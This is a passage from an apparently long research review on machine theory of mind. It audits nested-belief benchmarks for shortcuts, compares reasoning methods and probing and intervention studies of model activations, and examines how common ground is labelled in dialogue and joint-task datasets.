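The question is the same in both versions. A reader can answer it in the first version by knowing only the last move, but in the second the reader has to distinguish what all four people saw together from what Amy saw with only some of them.

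Effective order measures this difference. For a question that names *k* people, let *s*ⱼ be the latest event that settles the chain formed by the first *j* names. The effective order is the number of different events among them:

*r* = |{*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ}| ≤ *k*

The cake question has an effective order of 1 if everyone stays and 4 if they leave one by one. A question has full effective order when *r* = *k*.

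An event determines what Amy thinks Ben thinks only if Amy knows about it and believes, rightly or wrongly, that Ben does too. The measure therefore depends on who is secretly watching whom. When the man secretly watches the woman hide the apple, that single event determines both where he thinks it is and where he thinks she thinks it is, so a question about his second-order belief has an effective order of 1. A question about her second-order belief has an effective order of 2, because where she thinks he thinks the apple is still depends on an earlier event, when it was in the backpack.

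Full effective order doesn't rule out every shortcut. In the second cake story, Dan himself also believes that the cake is in the fridge, so a reader who ignored Amy, Ben and Carol would still give the right answer. If Dan had secretly watched the last move through the window, he would believe that the cake was in the basket, but the answer to the four-person question would still be the fridge. You et al. therefore check separately whether the answer to a nested question matches the answer to an easier one.

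### Most higher-order questions need fewer events

Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, built the ToMi test because biases in earlier datasets let programs pass without theory of mind. Its questions go up to second order, as do those of ExploreToM, the story generator that tracks every character's first- and second-order beliefs. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HI-TOM*, extended the same kind of story to fourth order. In a typical Hi-ToM story, five people enter a workshop, move a pear between containers and leave one after another, then some of them make false claims about where things are. Each question has 15 answer options. In 2023, GPT-4 answered about 59% of the questions correctly.

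You et al. worked out the effective order of the highest-level questions in all three tests from the story-generating programs' records of who did what. For ExploreToM, they covered only questions about locations.

| Test | People named | Questions | Average effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

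Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions need four events, and 89 need one or two. The most common reason a question needs fewer than four is that an added person saw the same event as somebody already in the chain. Another is that people left at different times but nobody moved the object in between. Also, 85% of the fourth-order questions have the same answer as a question about a shorter chain or about where the object really is.

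The same problem affects the results of *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), which reported that GPT-4 performed at or near human level on questions up to sixth order. You et al. found no statement in that test with an effective order above three. The test's order labels are also higher than those of the other tests because the reader is included as one of the minds.

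But a question with a low effective order can still be hard. Sclar and colleagues designed ExploreToM to search for stories that models get wrong. GPT-4o got 58% of its questions right when the answer depended on whose mind the question was about, but only 37% when everybody's answer would have been the same. Some models therefore have trouble just keeping track of events. The audit shows that scores on these tests, high or low, are weak evidence of how well models handle nested beliefs in particular.

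It also helps to explain some puzzling training results. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train a language model with 7 billion adjustable numbers on Hi-ToM questions of orders one to three. The model then scored 94.2% on unseen fourth-order questions but only 73.3% on first-order ones. On OpenToM, a separate test, none of the models they trained did significantly better than the original. Sarangi and Salam suspect that the models exploited patterns in Hi-ToM's templates. There are many such patterns to exploit, since 85% of the fourth-order answers match an easier answer.

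Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, found something similar with even smaller models. After training on questions up to third order, their smallest model's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 24% to 86%. Another model became nearly twice as accurate on Hi-ToM while its written reasoning shrank by 88%. The larger models wrote out sensible accounts of who believed what, but models trained to give only the answers scored about as well. Models can therefore reach high accuracy on Hi-ToM by very different methods, some of which probably involve no nested beliefs.

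### What happens when every level counts

To build a better test, You and colleagues decided who would know what before writing each story. HopToM has 100 sets of events, each written once as a story and once as a dialogue. Every text comes with five questions of full effective order, one for each order from first to fifth, and four controls, most of which have a lower effective order or share an answer with an easier question. None of the questions are multiple choice.

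These are the scores on the 1,000 full-order questions when the models answered directly, without an extended period of reasoning:

| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
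| Average | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

The sharp drop from first- to second-order beliefs is the most relevant result for silent video, where few people ask about fourth-order beliefs. These models can often identify what one person believes and still get wrong what another person thinks that person believes.

The scores depend heavily on how the models answer. With extended reasoning, the average rises to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. Giving Claude Opus 5.5 seven options to choose from raises its score on full-order questions from 35.2% to 89.2%, while GPT-6 Sol's score barely changes. Options let a model eliminate wrong answers, but such a large jump suggests that Claude's open-ended score understates what it can work out. The 20% average at fourth order measures quick, unaided answers rather than the limit of what these models can do.

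People also found the questions hard. Twenty adults read three of the stories and answered without being able to look back. On full-order questions they scored 58.3%, 31.7%, 58.3%, 6.7% and 11.7% from first to fifth order. They scored 41.7% on the fourth-order controls, compared with 6.7% on the full fourth-order questions, so an easier route to the answer helped. The human scores aren't a fair benchmark for the models, which had access to the text while answering. The scores are also noisy because each comes from only three questions, which may be why people did better at third order than at second.

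You and colleagues then looked at why two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, go wrong. Many of their wrong answers would have been correct for a shorter question. At fourth order, this was true of 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen3's. At second order, most errors gave the last-named person's own belief, as if the question had not mentioned anybody else.

To find out which evidence produced these answers, they blocked the models from using one paragraph of the story at a time. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the event that settled the full chain typically divided the probability of its answer by more than 100,000. When a model had instead given the answer for a shorter chain, hiding that paragraph made almost no difference. In 81% of these cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen3, the paragraph that mattered most was the one that settled the shorter chain.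 So these errors come from relying on evidence for the wrong chain of people, not from misreading the right evidence.

### Two ways to keep the chain straight

RecToM, a method from Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, builds one person's view inside another's. A language model first turns the story into a list of events and the state of the world after each. For the four-person cake question, RecToM then works through the names in order:

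1. From the full list, it constructs Amy's view, which contains all four moves.
2. From Amy's view, it constructs what she thinks Ben saw, which leaves out the move to the basket.
3. From that, it constructs Carol's view, which also leaves out the move to the cupboard.
4. From Carol's view, it constructs Dan's, which contains only the first move.

RecToM assumes that someone who misses an event keeps their earlier belief. In the last view, the cake is in the fridge, so the nested question becomes an ordinary question about where the cake is.

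On 400 Hi-ToM questions, RecToM scored 100% with two language models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, and at least 98.5% with two others. GPT-5.4 scored 77.75% with only an instruction to reason step by step. However, RecToM used about 11 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per question.

In HopTrace, You and colleagues' own method, the language model reads the story only once and writes a record of each event, including where the object went, who knew about it and who knew that they knew. If Dan secretly watches the last move, its record contains Dan → Amy, which means that he knows what she saw but she doesn't know what he saw. An ordinary program then answers each question by searching backwards for the latest record that fits the question's whole chain of names. In the cake story, it has to go back to the first move to find Dan.

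You et al. compared the two methods on the 500 full-order questions about HopToM's stories, using the same four language models as before. They also included the method from *TimeToM* (2024), which looks for periods when the people in the question had access to the same events.

| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% | 55.2% |
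| TimeToM | 72.5% | 67.5% | 45.8% | 48.3% | 42.5% | 55.3% |
| RecToM | 74.5% | 64.8% | 49.0% | 45.0% | 41.3% | 54.9% |
| HopTrace | 91.8% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% | 76.6% |

HopTrace is far better from third order upwards but no better than TimeToM at second order. It also uses far fewer tokens, about 4,200 per story compared with about 165,000 for RecToM.

The comparison favors HopTrace, because its program follows the same rule that You and colleagues used to define the correct answers. In one check, the program answered all 90 questions correctly when given perfect records, so its errors there came from the records. RecToM was at a disadvantage because Lei and colleagues designed it for tests that specify what each person can observe. In Hi-ToM, being in the room is usually enough to observe what happens, while people in HopToM's stories may be in the room but not paying attention,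 or may misread what they see. A fairer comparison would use full-order questions that neither group had written.

RecToM's perfect score is also less reliable than it looks. When You and colleagues ran RecToM on all of Hi-ToM, it averaged 72.0%. With Gemini 3 Flash it scored 67.5%, compared with the 98.5% that Lei and colleagues report for Gemini-3. Part of the difference may come from faulty answer keys. Hi-ToM contains two copies of every question, and for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions the copies have different answers marked as correct. A method that reasoned perfectly could lose marks on these, and a different selection of questions could hide the problem.

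Both remedies rely on a language model to interpret the story and on a hand-written procedure to handle the nested beliefs. This is a sensible way to get correct answers, but it doesn't teach a network the procedure, and it leaves open whether a network can learn it from first-order examples.

### Would ToMNN's questions pass the check?

Most of ToMNN's second-order questions would fail. If Oliver saw Jack leave, working out what Oliver thinks Jack believes requires knowing both Oliver's own move, which determines Oliver's belief, and Jack's earlier move. If Jack saw Oliver leave, Oliver's move determines both Oliver's belief and what he thinks Jack believes. If they were never in the room together, the answer key again gives Oliver's own belief, although he has no evidence about Jack.

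With *n* people and *m* arrows, *m* of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of names produce a question that needs two events. The next table gives this share for each three-container setting, assuming that Wang and Wang drew people and containers evenly, as their procedure suggests. It also shows the score a program would get by ignoring the second name and always giving the first person's own belief.

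| People, arrows | Questions that need two events | First person's own belief | ToMNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 33% | 77.8% | 78.7% |
| 5, 7 | 35% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| 5, 8 | 40% | 73.3% | 62.3% |
| 6, 7 | 23% | 84.4% | 65.9% |
| 6, 8 | 27% | 82.2% | 61.9% |
| 6, 9 | 30% | 80.0% | 55.8% |

A program with no second-order beliefs would nearly match ToMNN in the simplest setting and beat it in the other five. The chance score of 33.3% is therefore the wrong comparison, because a network that has learned only first-order beliefs would not have to pick a container at random. A more natural fallback is to answer a first-order question about one of the people named.

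If a network chose one of the named people at random and gave that person's own belief, it would score 66.7% at second order and 55.6% at third with three containers, since the correct answer is always the belief of somebody in the question. ToMNN's averages over the six settings are 65.8% and 58.4%. Such a network would also show the large drop from first to second order and the smaller drop to third, a pattern Wang and Wang compare to human development. Adding a container would have a weak effect, as it does for ToMNN, because the network would be choosing between people. Random choice doesn't explain why the scores vary so much between settings, but it shows that a network could average about as high as ToMNN with little nested reasoning.

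None of this proves that ToMNN lacks second-order beliefs. In the simplest setting, it would score 78.7% if it correctly answered every one-event question and about 36% of the two-event questions, which is close to guessing. It would get the same score if it correctly answered every two-event question and about 68% of the one-event questions. Scoring the two kinds of question separately would settle this, and Wang and Wang could do so without further training.

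The larger networks are the best reason to think that networks do more than give the first person's belief. In the simplest setting, always giving that belief would score at most 72% at third order, so an accuracy above 80% would require a better method. The larger networks may still have found another shortcut that works on these stories.

A related experiment with a pretrained model had mixed results. When Sarangi and Salam trained their 7-billion-parameter model only on first-order Hi-ToM questions, its second-order accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.7%, but its fourth-order accuracy fell from 34.2% to 27.5%. The second-order gain was about as large as the first-order one. However, the model had already been exposed to nested beliefs, and most second-order questions in Hi-ToM can be answered using only one event, so the gain doesn't show that first-order training taught it anything about nesting.

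ToMNN's result also concerns text, as Wang and Wang acknowledge. Its stories list every entrance, move and exit in order, which makes the task easier, as PIP-ToM's event lists do. Wang and Wang suggest turning the stories into images for a network that can process them.

MToMnet could not be tested in the same way without changes. With first-order labels alone, its outputs for second-order beliefs would never be trained. ToMNN can produce an answer to a second-order question after first-order training because the question is part of its input. A video version of the test would need a model that also takes the question as input, along with scenes in which the first-named person's own belief is often the wrong answer.

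## What do a model's activations show about the beliefs it represents?

A network can answer second-order questions correctly by using a shortcut, as Wang and Wang's ToMNN may have done, so some researchers look at what happens inside a network before it answers. As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Within a layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. If a model keeps track of what a character believes, its activations should represent that belief.

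### Reading a belief with a probe

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of beliefs in Mistral-7B, a small language model. In one of their stories, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement about what the pitcher contains and recorded the activations of every attention head at the last token.

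| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True according to Noor | True in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | Oat milk | Yes | No |

They then trained probes on each head, one to predict the third column and one to predict the fourth. A probe is a very simple classifier:

P(true according to Noor) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *x* + *b*)))

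Here *x* is the head's list of activations. Training adjusts only the weights *w* and the number *b*, not the language model.

Probes on many attention heads predicted reality accurately. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Neither the statement nor whether Noor saw the swap predicts the third column by itself, and a weighted sum of the two gets at most three of the four rows right. Since a probe can only compute a weighted sum, the model had probably already combined the two facts.

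A successful probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and the model may never use it. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In one model, a probe at the colour word could distinguish perfectly between colours that came from the belief and colours that came from reality. But the part of the activations there that controlled the model's answers did not separate the two. Changes designed to alter the model's answers about Anna's belief altered its answers about reality almost as effectively.

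### Testing use by changing activations

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change the activations while it is running and see whether its answers change. Zhu and colleagues chose the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their activations:

*x* → *x* + α σ θ

The direction θ comes from a probe's weights, σ is how much the activations normally vary in that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift.

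The probe read Noor's belief accurately, but shifting Mistral's activations in the direction it used had almost no effect. A more complicated probe, trained to identify which row of the table applied, gave a better direction. This direction pointed towards the last row, where Noor believes the statement but it is false. The table below gives the percentage of questions about beliefs each model answered correctly. "Both" means the model answered correctly for both versions of a story.

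| Model and shift | She sees the change | She doesn't | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no shift | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, last-row direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, no shift | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B, last-row direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The Mistral result is good evidence that the direction affects the model's answers. The DeepSeek result is weaker evidence, because the model improved on false beliefs but got worse on true ones, and it got both versions right barely more often than before. A general push away from what is actually true would have much the same effect.

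Zhu and colleagues also applied the direction from the belief questions to questions about what a character would do next, and Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 30% to 40%. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later experiments found that belief representations become more reliable in larger models and after training to follow instructions. However, representations of other people's beliefs still changed with irrelevant details of the prompt, while representations of reality were fairly stable.

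This kind of experiment needs more than one random direction as a control. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by Steele, Wen and Han, a direction calculated from average activations changed 48% of a model's answers, which is within the range of 16% to 58% for 20 random directions of the same size.

### GridToM's three views of the same events

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, applied Zhu and colleagues' method to multimodal models. Their dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 short videos, with written descriptions, of two coloured triangles moving between three rooms on a small grid. Each video comes in three versions. One shows everything, and each of the other two shows only what one of the triangles can see, hiding anything beyond a closed door.

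In a typical story, White enters the red room and closes the door while Yellow watches. Yellow then enters the green room, and White moves to the purple room. If Yellow left the green door open, Yellow sees the move and knows that White is in the purple room. Otherwise, Yellow still thinks White is in the red room. The first-order question is where Yellow thinks White is, and the second-order question is where White thinks that Yellow thinks White is.

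The videos come in pairs that differ in whether the door is open, so a model that ignores the door gets one of each pair right. The next table gives the percentages for models that received the written description and seven frames from the full view. "Shifted" means that Li and colleagues moved the activations of selected heads in a direction found by probes.

| Model | First order: true belief | False belief | Both | Second order: true belief | False belief | Both |
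|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 100.0 | 6.2 | 50.0 | 47.3 | 5.3 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 53.2 | 42.8 | 0.8 | 48.7 | 39.8 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video, shifted | 63.8 | 51.6 | 22.0 | 61.1 | 42.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 26.6 | 97.0 | 23.6 | 64.3 | 37.8 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2-VL, shifted | 60.4 | 97.4 | 31.2 | 75.1 | 46.6 | 24.2 |
| People | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

GPT-4o nearly always answered that Yellow thought White was still in the old room, even when Yellow had watched White leave. This is the opposite of reality bias. Li and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on patterns learned from false-belief stories, which seems plausible given how often such stories appear in print.

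The probes succeeded on many heads from the middle layers to the last, but not on heads in the earliest layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the models distinguish between the triangles' perspectives. But for first-order false beliefs, the probes' positive examples used Yellow's restricted video and the negative examples used the full video. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting that part of the picture was hidden, without detecting a belief.

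The gains from shifting activations are also hard to interpret. The shift raised the share of pairs in which LLaVA got both videos right from 0.8% to 22.0%, but random guessing would get 25%. Without the shift, LLaVA seems to have given the same answer to both videos in almost every pair, so any disturbance that made its answers less uniform would have raised the score. Its accuracy on first-order true beliefs did rise to 63.8%, which is more than noise would explain. Li and colleagues found that shifting along a direction based on the full view helped less, but their main results don't include random directions for comparison.

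The first-order scores for the shifted Qwen2-VL can't all describe the same set of answers. A model that is right about 60.4% of the true beliefs and 97.4% of the false ones must be right about both in at least 57.8% of pairs, but the reported figure is 31.2%. The researchers may have chosen the strength of the shift separately for each score.

### Could a probe pass the second-order test by looking at the door?

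The second-order stories add a detail about what White sees on leaving the red room. In the true-belief stories, the green door stays as White sees it. In the false-belief stories, Yellow opens or closes it at that exact moment, without White realising. The last column gives the answers printed in the paper's examples.

| How the green door looks to White | What Yellow does then | Yellow thinks White is in | White thinks Yellow thinks White is in | Printed answer |
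|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Leaves it open | Purple | Purple | Red |
| Closed | Leaves it closed | Red | Red | Purple |
| Closed | Opens it | Purple | Red | Red |
| Open | Closes it | Red | Purple | Purple |

The fourth column depends only on how the door looks to White. A probe could therefore succeed by checking whether "open" goes with "purple" and "closed" with "red" in the activations, without needing a representation of what White thinks Yellow believes. Timing alone would not be enough, because it separates true second-order beliefs from false ones, and each kind includes both answers.

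The first two printed answers also appear to be reversed. People scored 99.9% on the true-belief questions, so the key used for scoring was probably correct. But if the labels used to train the probes contained the same mistake, every label would be the opposite of Yellow's own belief. A probe could then score perfectly by decoding that first-order belief and inverting it. The statements that accompany these stories also mention only what Yellow believes and omit White.

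A better test would train the probe on stories about doors and then try it on stories without doors. In those, White might catch Yellow's eye through a window, or wrongly think that Yellow had noticed. A probe that had learned only to match doors with rooms would fail on these stories.

### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tried to trace the whole computation that leads to an answer. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B, a language model with 80 layers, the process has four steps:

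1. The model marks the order in which things appear. Bob, the bottle and the beer are the first person, object and drink, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are the second.
2. It binds them together by copying the markers for each person and object to the token for the drink. The activations for "coffee" now also indicate "second person, second object".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their markers reach the final token. Attention heads look back for the drink with matching markers and retrieve its position, "second drink".
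4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention heads look back again, this time for the second drink, and retrieve the word "coffee".

The researchers call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. The evidence comes from interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run of the model into another. In one, they ran the model on a second story that reversed the order of the people and objects and used new drinks. The right answer for this story was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When they copied the final token's activations from after layer 56 into the run on the original story, the model answered "tea". When they copied them from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer".

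"Beer" is the wrong answer for both stories, but it is the first drink in the original story. The model must therefore have received an instruction to fetch the first drink, rather than the word "tea". This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the researchers' proposed mechanism predicted an answer that would otherwise make no sense.

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model needs another lookback, which takes place at about layers 24 to 31. The model marks the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens use the mark to retrieve information about Carla, probably her position in the order. The model can then answer that Bob believes the cup contains coffee, instead of "unknown".

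Prakash and colleagues did not show any of this for second-order beliefs, because they asked only what one person believes about a container. Their evidence on first-order beliefs is also limited, because in the main experiments each container is filled only once, so Bob may not know what is in the cup but he is never mistaken about it. They found signs of the same mechanism in stories with false beliefs, including ones like Noor's, but could not repeat all their experiments with those stories.

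### Is there a separate mechanism for nested beliefs?

Steele and colleagues tested second-order beliefs after working out how models separate a belief from reality. In their account, one part of the activations, the value slot, holds a colour, such as blue if Anna believes the cup is blue. Another part, the router, acts at the end of the question and selects whether the answer comes from Anna's belief or from reality. When they removed the router for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B, the model's accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference, so the model evidently uses the router.

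In Steele and colleagues' simplest second-order text, Ben thinks a cup is blue, but Anna knows it is red. The model has to say what colour Anna thinks Ben believes the cup is. The instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered "blue" 94% of the time. The slot that the researchers had found using first-order questions also controlled the second-order answers, with 90% of its usual effect. They conclude that nested beliefs reuse the first-order slot.

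This experiment isn't enough to support that conclusion. Blue is also what Ben himself believes, so a model that ignored Anna would still give the right answer and would naturally use the first-order slot. This is the same shortcut that You and colleagues found in most of the older written tests.

A second experiment avoids the shortcut by using a story about deception in which the nested belief, the first-order belief and reality each involve a different colour. In a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the nested question had its own router. Swapping this router with the first-order one did not change the answers, as expected if the two have different functions. This is the most direct evidence so far that a language model represents a second-order belief differently from a first-order one, but it comes from a single model, and Steele and colleagues describe it as preliminary.

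The separate router may not be specific to minds. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* reports the same pattern for beliefs that somebody used to hold and, in three model families, for a painting that somebody has a belief about. Models may create a new router whenever a text puts one context inside another. That would still be a good way to represent second-order beliefs, but it would be less specific to minds than the term "theory of mind" suggests.

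None of these experiments tests for common ground. A probe for it would need pairs of scenes like the cup on the table and the cup behind the glass, which differ in common ground but not in the first four of the five minds. With most other pairs, the probe could succeed by detecting only the individual beliefs.

### What separates MToMnet's two modules?

MToMnet has one module per person. Bortoletto and colleagues compared the two modules' outputs, h1 and h2, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They plotted each output as a point along the first two of these directions. In their examples from both BOSS and TBD, the points from the two modules form clearly separate groups. They take this to show that each module represents its own person's cues differently, and that separate modules are valuable.

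The separation is real, but it is poor evidence about beliefs. The modules have separate weights that start from different random numbers, so the fifth number in h1 has no particular connection with the fifth number in h2. The two groups might well separate even if both modules received the same person's data, or before any training, and both possibilities are easy to check. The charts also don't mark what anyone believes in each clip.

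Probing h1 for the labels "update" and "null" would add little, because MToMnet's output layers already learn to predict them. A more informative probe would test for information the network wasn't trained to output, such as where the woman thinks her partner thinks the apple is. TBD's location fields might supply the correct answers for training and testing this probe. The test videos would have to be ones that weren't used to train either the network or the probe.

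An intervention could then show whether the network uses the right evidence for second-order beliefs. In the common-ground version, the man's module passes its memory to the part of the network that predicts the woman's beliefs. Suppose two clips look the same to her, but in one he has left the room and in the other he is secretly watching. Copying his module's memory from the second clip into the first should change the prediction for his own belief from "null" to "update". It should leave m12, her belief about his mind, at "null", because she has learned nothing new about him. Replacing her view with one where she notices him watching should change m12 to "update". If all three results held, they would show that the network's prediction of her belief about him depends on what she can see, which a chart of h1 and h2 cannot establish.

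## How is common ground predicted from conversation and joint tasks?

In silent video, a program has to infer common ground mostly from glances. When people can speak, much of the process is explicit, because one person asserts something and the other accepts, questions or corrects it. The program has to work out what each remark claims and track whether the listener has accepted it. The claims can be about anything, not just objects in view.

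### Labelling a conversation

Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Common Ground*, labelled four recorded conversations between close friends or relatives. They split each remark into claims and marked whether each speaker believed each claim was certainly true, possibly true or certainly false, or held no belief about it. They then marked whether each speaker would consider the claim newly added to the common ground, already part of it or rejected.

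Each speaker therefore has a separate common ground, so unlike the five minds, these labels can represent Ben's mistake when he waves to Anna.

In one of the conversations, speaker A asks whether B is not smoking now. B answers that B is smoking, and A says "yeah" and admits having had a few too. The annotators labelled each speaker's belief and the common ground. The two middle columns follow from what each speaker has heard.

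| After | A believes | B believes | A thinks B believes | B thinks A believes | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's question | Nothing either way | B smokes | A doesn't know | Nothing either way | Nothing yet about whether B smokes |
| B's answer | B smokes | B smokes | B smokes | B smokes, if A heard | B smokes |
| A's reply | B smokes | B smokes | B smokes | B smokes | B smokes; A's own admission awaits a response |

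The annotators add B's smoking to the common ground at the point where B answers, before A gives any sign of hearing. They can do this because they read ahead, but a program following a live conversation can't. *Conversational Grounding* (2024) describes an older scheme that avoids the problem by treating several remarks as one unit of common ground, so an answer and its acknowledgement can count together.

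Another exchange shows why knowing both people's beliefs isn't enough to determine their common ground. A asks whether B has been having an easy life. A thinks it's possible, but B knows it's false and can tell from the question what A thinks. The annotators still don't mark the claim as rejected until B says "not really", because until then A doesn't know B's view, and B knows that. They then add the claim that B has not been having an easy life to both speakers' common ground.

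Markowska and colleagues trained a small language model, FLAN-T5, on three conversations and tested it on the fourth. When given the speakers' correct beliefs, the best version labelled common ground with 91.8% accuracy. Without them, the best version scored 79.2%, about the same as the 79% it would get by always answering "just added". The F1 score for rejected claims fell from 99.5 to 15.8. The hard part was evidently working out what each speaker believed.

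In a conversation, both people normally hear everything that either of them says, so they usually know about the beliefs they have each expressed. A model can therefore usually work out the common ground from their individual beliefs, whereas nobody could do so in the example of the two people on either side of the glass. This shortcut fails when somebody mishears.

### Turning the labels into nested questions

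Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues (2024), in *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours*, used these labels to build Common-ToM, a test with 7,374 yes-or-no questions. One question is whether B believes that A believes B is smoking. They wrote questions for the moment each claim first came up and for every moment its status changed. Each moment has 18 questions, one for each combination of speaker (two), level of nesting (three) and degree of certainty (three).

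The answers come from rules:

- **First order:** A believes the claim if A's belief label says so. "Certainly true" also counts as "possibly true".
- **Second order, for a true claim:** A thinks B believes it if A treats it as common ground and B's belief label matches.
- **Second order, for a false claim:** A thinks B is certain it is false if A knows that it was rejected and B's label is "certainly false".
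- **Third order:** What A thinks B thinks A believes depends on A's own belief and A's view of the common ground.

The second-order rules check what B really believes, so they give the wrong answer when A is mistaken about B's belief. Suppose Anna thinks she and Ben have agreed to meet on Friday, but Ben misheard and is certain they are not meeting then. Anna thinks Ben believes they are meeting on Friday, but the rules produce the answer "no" because he doesn't believe it. Soubki and colleagues kept a separate common ground for each speaker partly to allow for false beliefs, but these rules can't capture a false second-order belief like Anna's. The effect on the scores is small, because only 54 of the questions come from moments when the two speakers' common-ground labels differ.

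A bigger problem is that few questions require nested reasoning. According to the label counts, about 82% come from moments when both speakers have the same belief and the claim is already in the common ground or rejected. At those moments, the rules give the same answer at every level of nesting. You and colleagues found a similar shortcut in older tests based on stories.

The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

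| System | First order | Second order | Third order | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | – | – | – | 54.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7 | 57.7 | 53.0 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4 | 65.5 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 63.4 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on the questions | 64.8 | 63.9 | 63.2 | 64.0 |
| ReCoG | 70.4 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 71.0 |
| People | 85.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

Soubki and colleagues' own system, ReCoG, uses a version of FLAN-T5 with 250 million parameters to predict each speaker's belief. A set of rules then turns the two beliefs into common ground, and the rules from the answer key produce the final "yes" or "no". ReCoG beat a trained Mistral model about 28 times its size by 7 percentage points.

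Soubki and colleagues conclude that systems need to model beliefs and common ground explicitly. Their result is decent evidence for predicting beliefs as a separate step, but weaker evidence about nested beliefs. ReCoG already led the trained Mistral by 5.6 points on first-order questions, and it benefited from using the same rules as the answer key. ReCoG also assigns the same common ground to both speakers, so it can't represent a misunderstanding about what they share.

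The human score is imprecise because it comes from two graduate students who answered 30 questions each. Their true accuracy could plausibly be from 68% to 88%. The comparison also includes no language models newer than 2023, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

### Asking the players themselves

*MindCraft* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021) collected beliefs directly from people working on a joint task. Pairs of players in the video game Minecraft had to make a particular material by mining and combining blocks. Each player had only part of the recipe, and often only some of the necessary tools, so they had to cooperate by text chat.

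Every 75 seconds, the game paused and both players answered three questions, about what had been made, who knew how to make what, and what somebody was making now. The questions were paired, so if one player had to say whether they knew how to make yellow wool, the other had to say whether their partner knew. One player's belief about the other's mind can therefore be checked directly, which is not possible with TBD or BOSS.

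Over 100 games, the players' answers about the current task matched about 12% of the time at the start and over 60% by the end. Answers about each other's knowledge also converged. Answers about finished tasks matched about 80% of the time throughout, probably because players could see the results. However, these were yes-or-no questions, so two players who always answered "no" would agree every time.

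Bara and colleagues count matching answers as common ground, which overstates how much common ground the players have. If one player makes blue wool while the other secretly watches, both will correctly answer that the first player has made it, but the first may not know that the second knows. When answers to the yellow-wool question match, one player is right about what the other knows, but the other may not realise this.

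*Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (2023) lists the prediction tasks based on this dataset. A program takes one player's point of view and predicts what the partner is working on, whether the partner believes a step is finished and who finished it, and whether the partner knows how to do it. None of these tasks requires the program to predict directly what the two players hold in common.

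### Groups solving physical puzzles

With three or more people, a program also has to decide how many of them must accept a claim before it becomes common ground. Khebour, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue*, define common ground as the relevant claims that everyone in the group accepts as true. They studied groups of three who used a balance scale to work out the weights of five coloured blocks. Their system sorts the possible claims into three lists:

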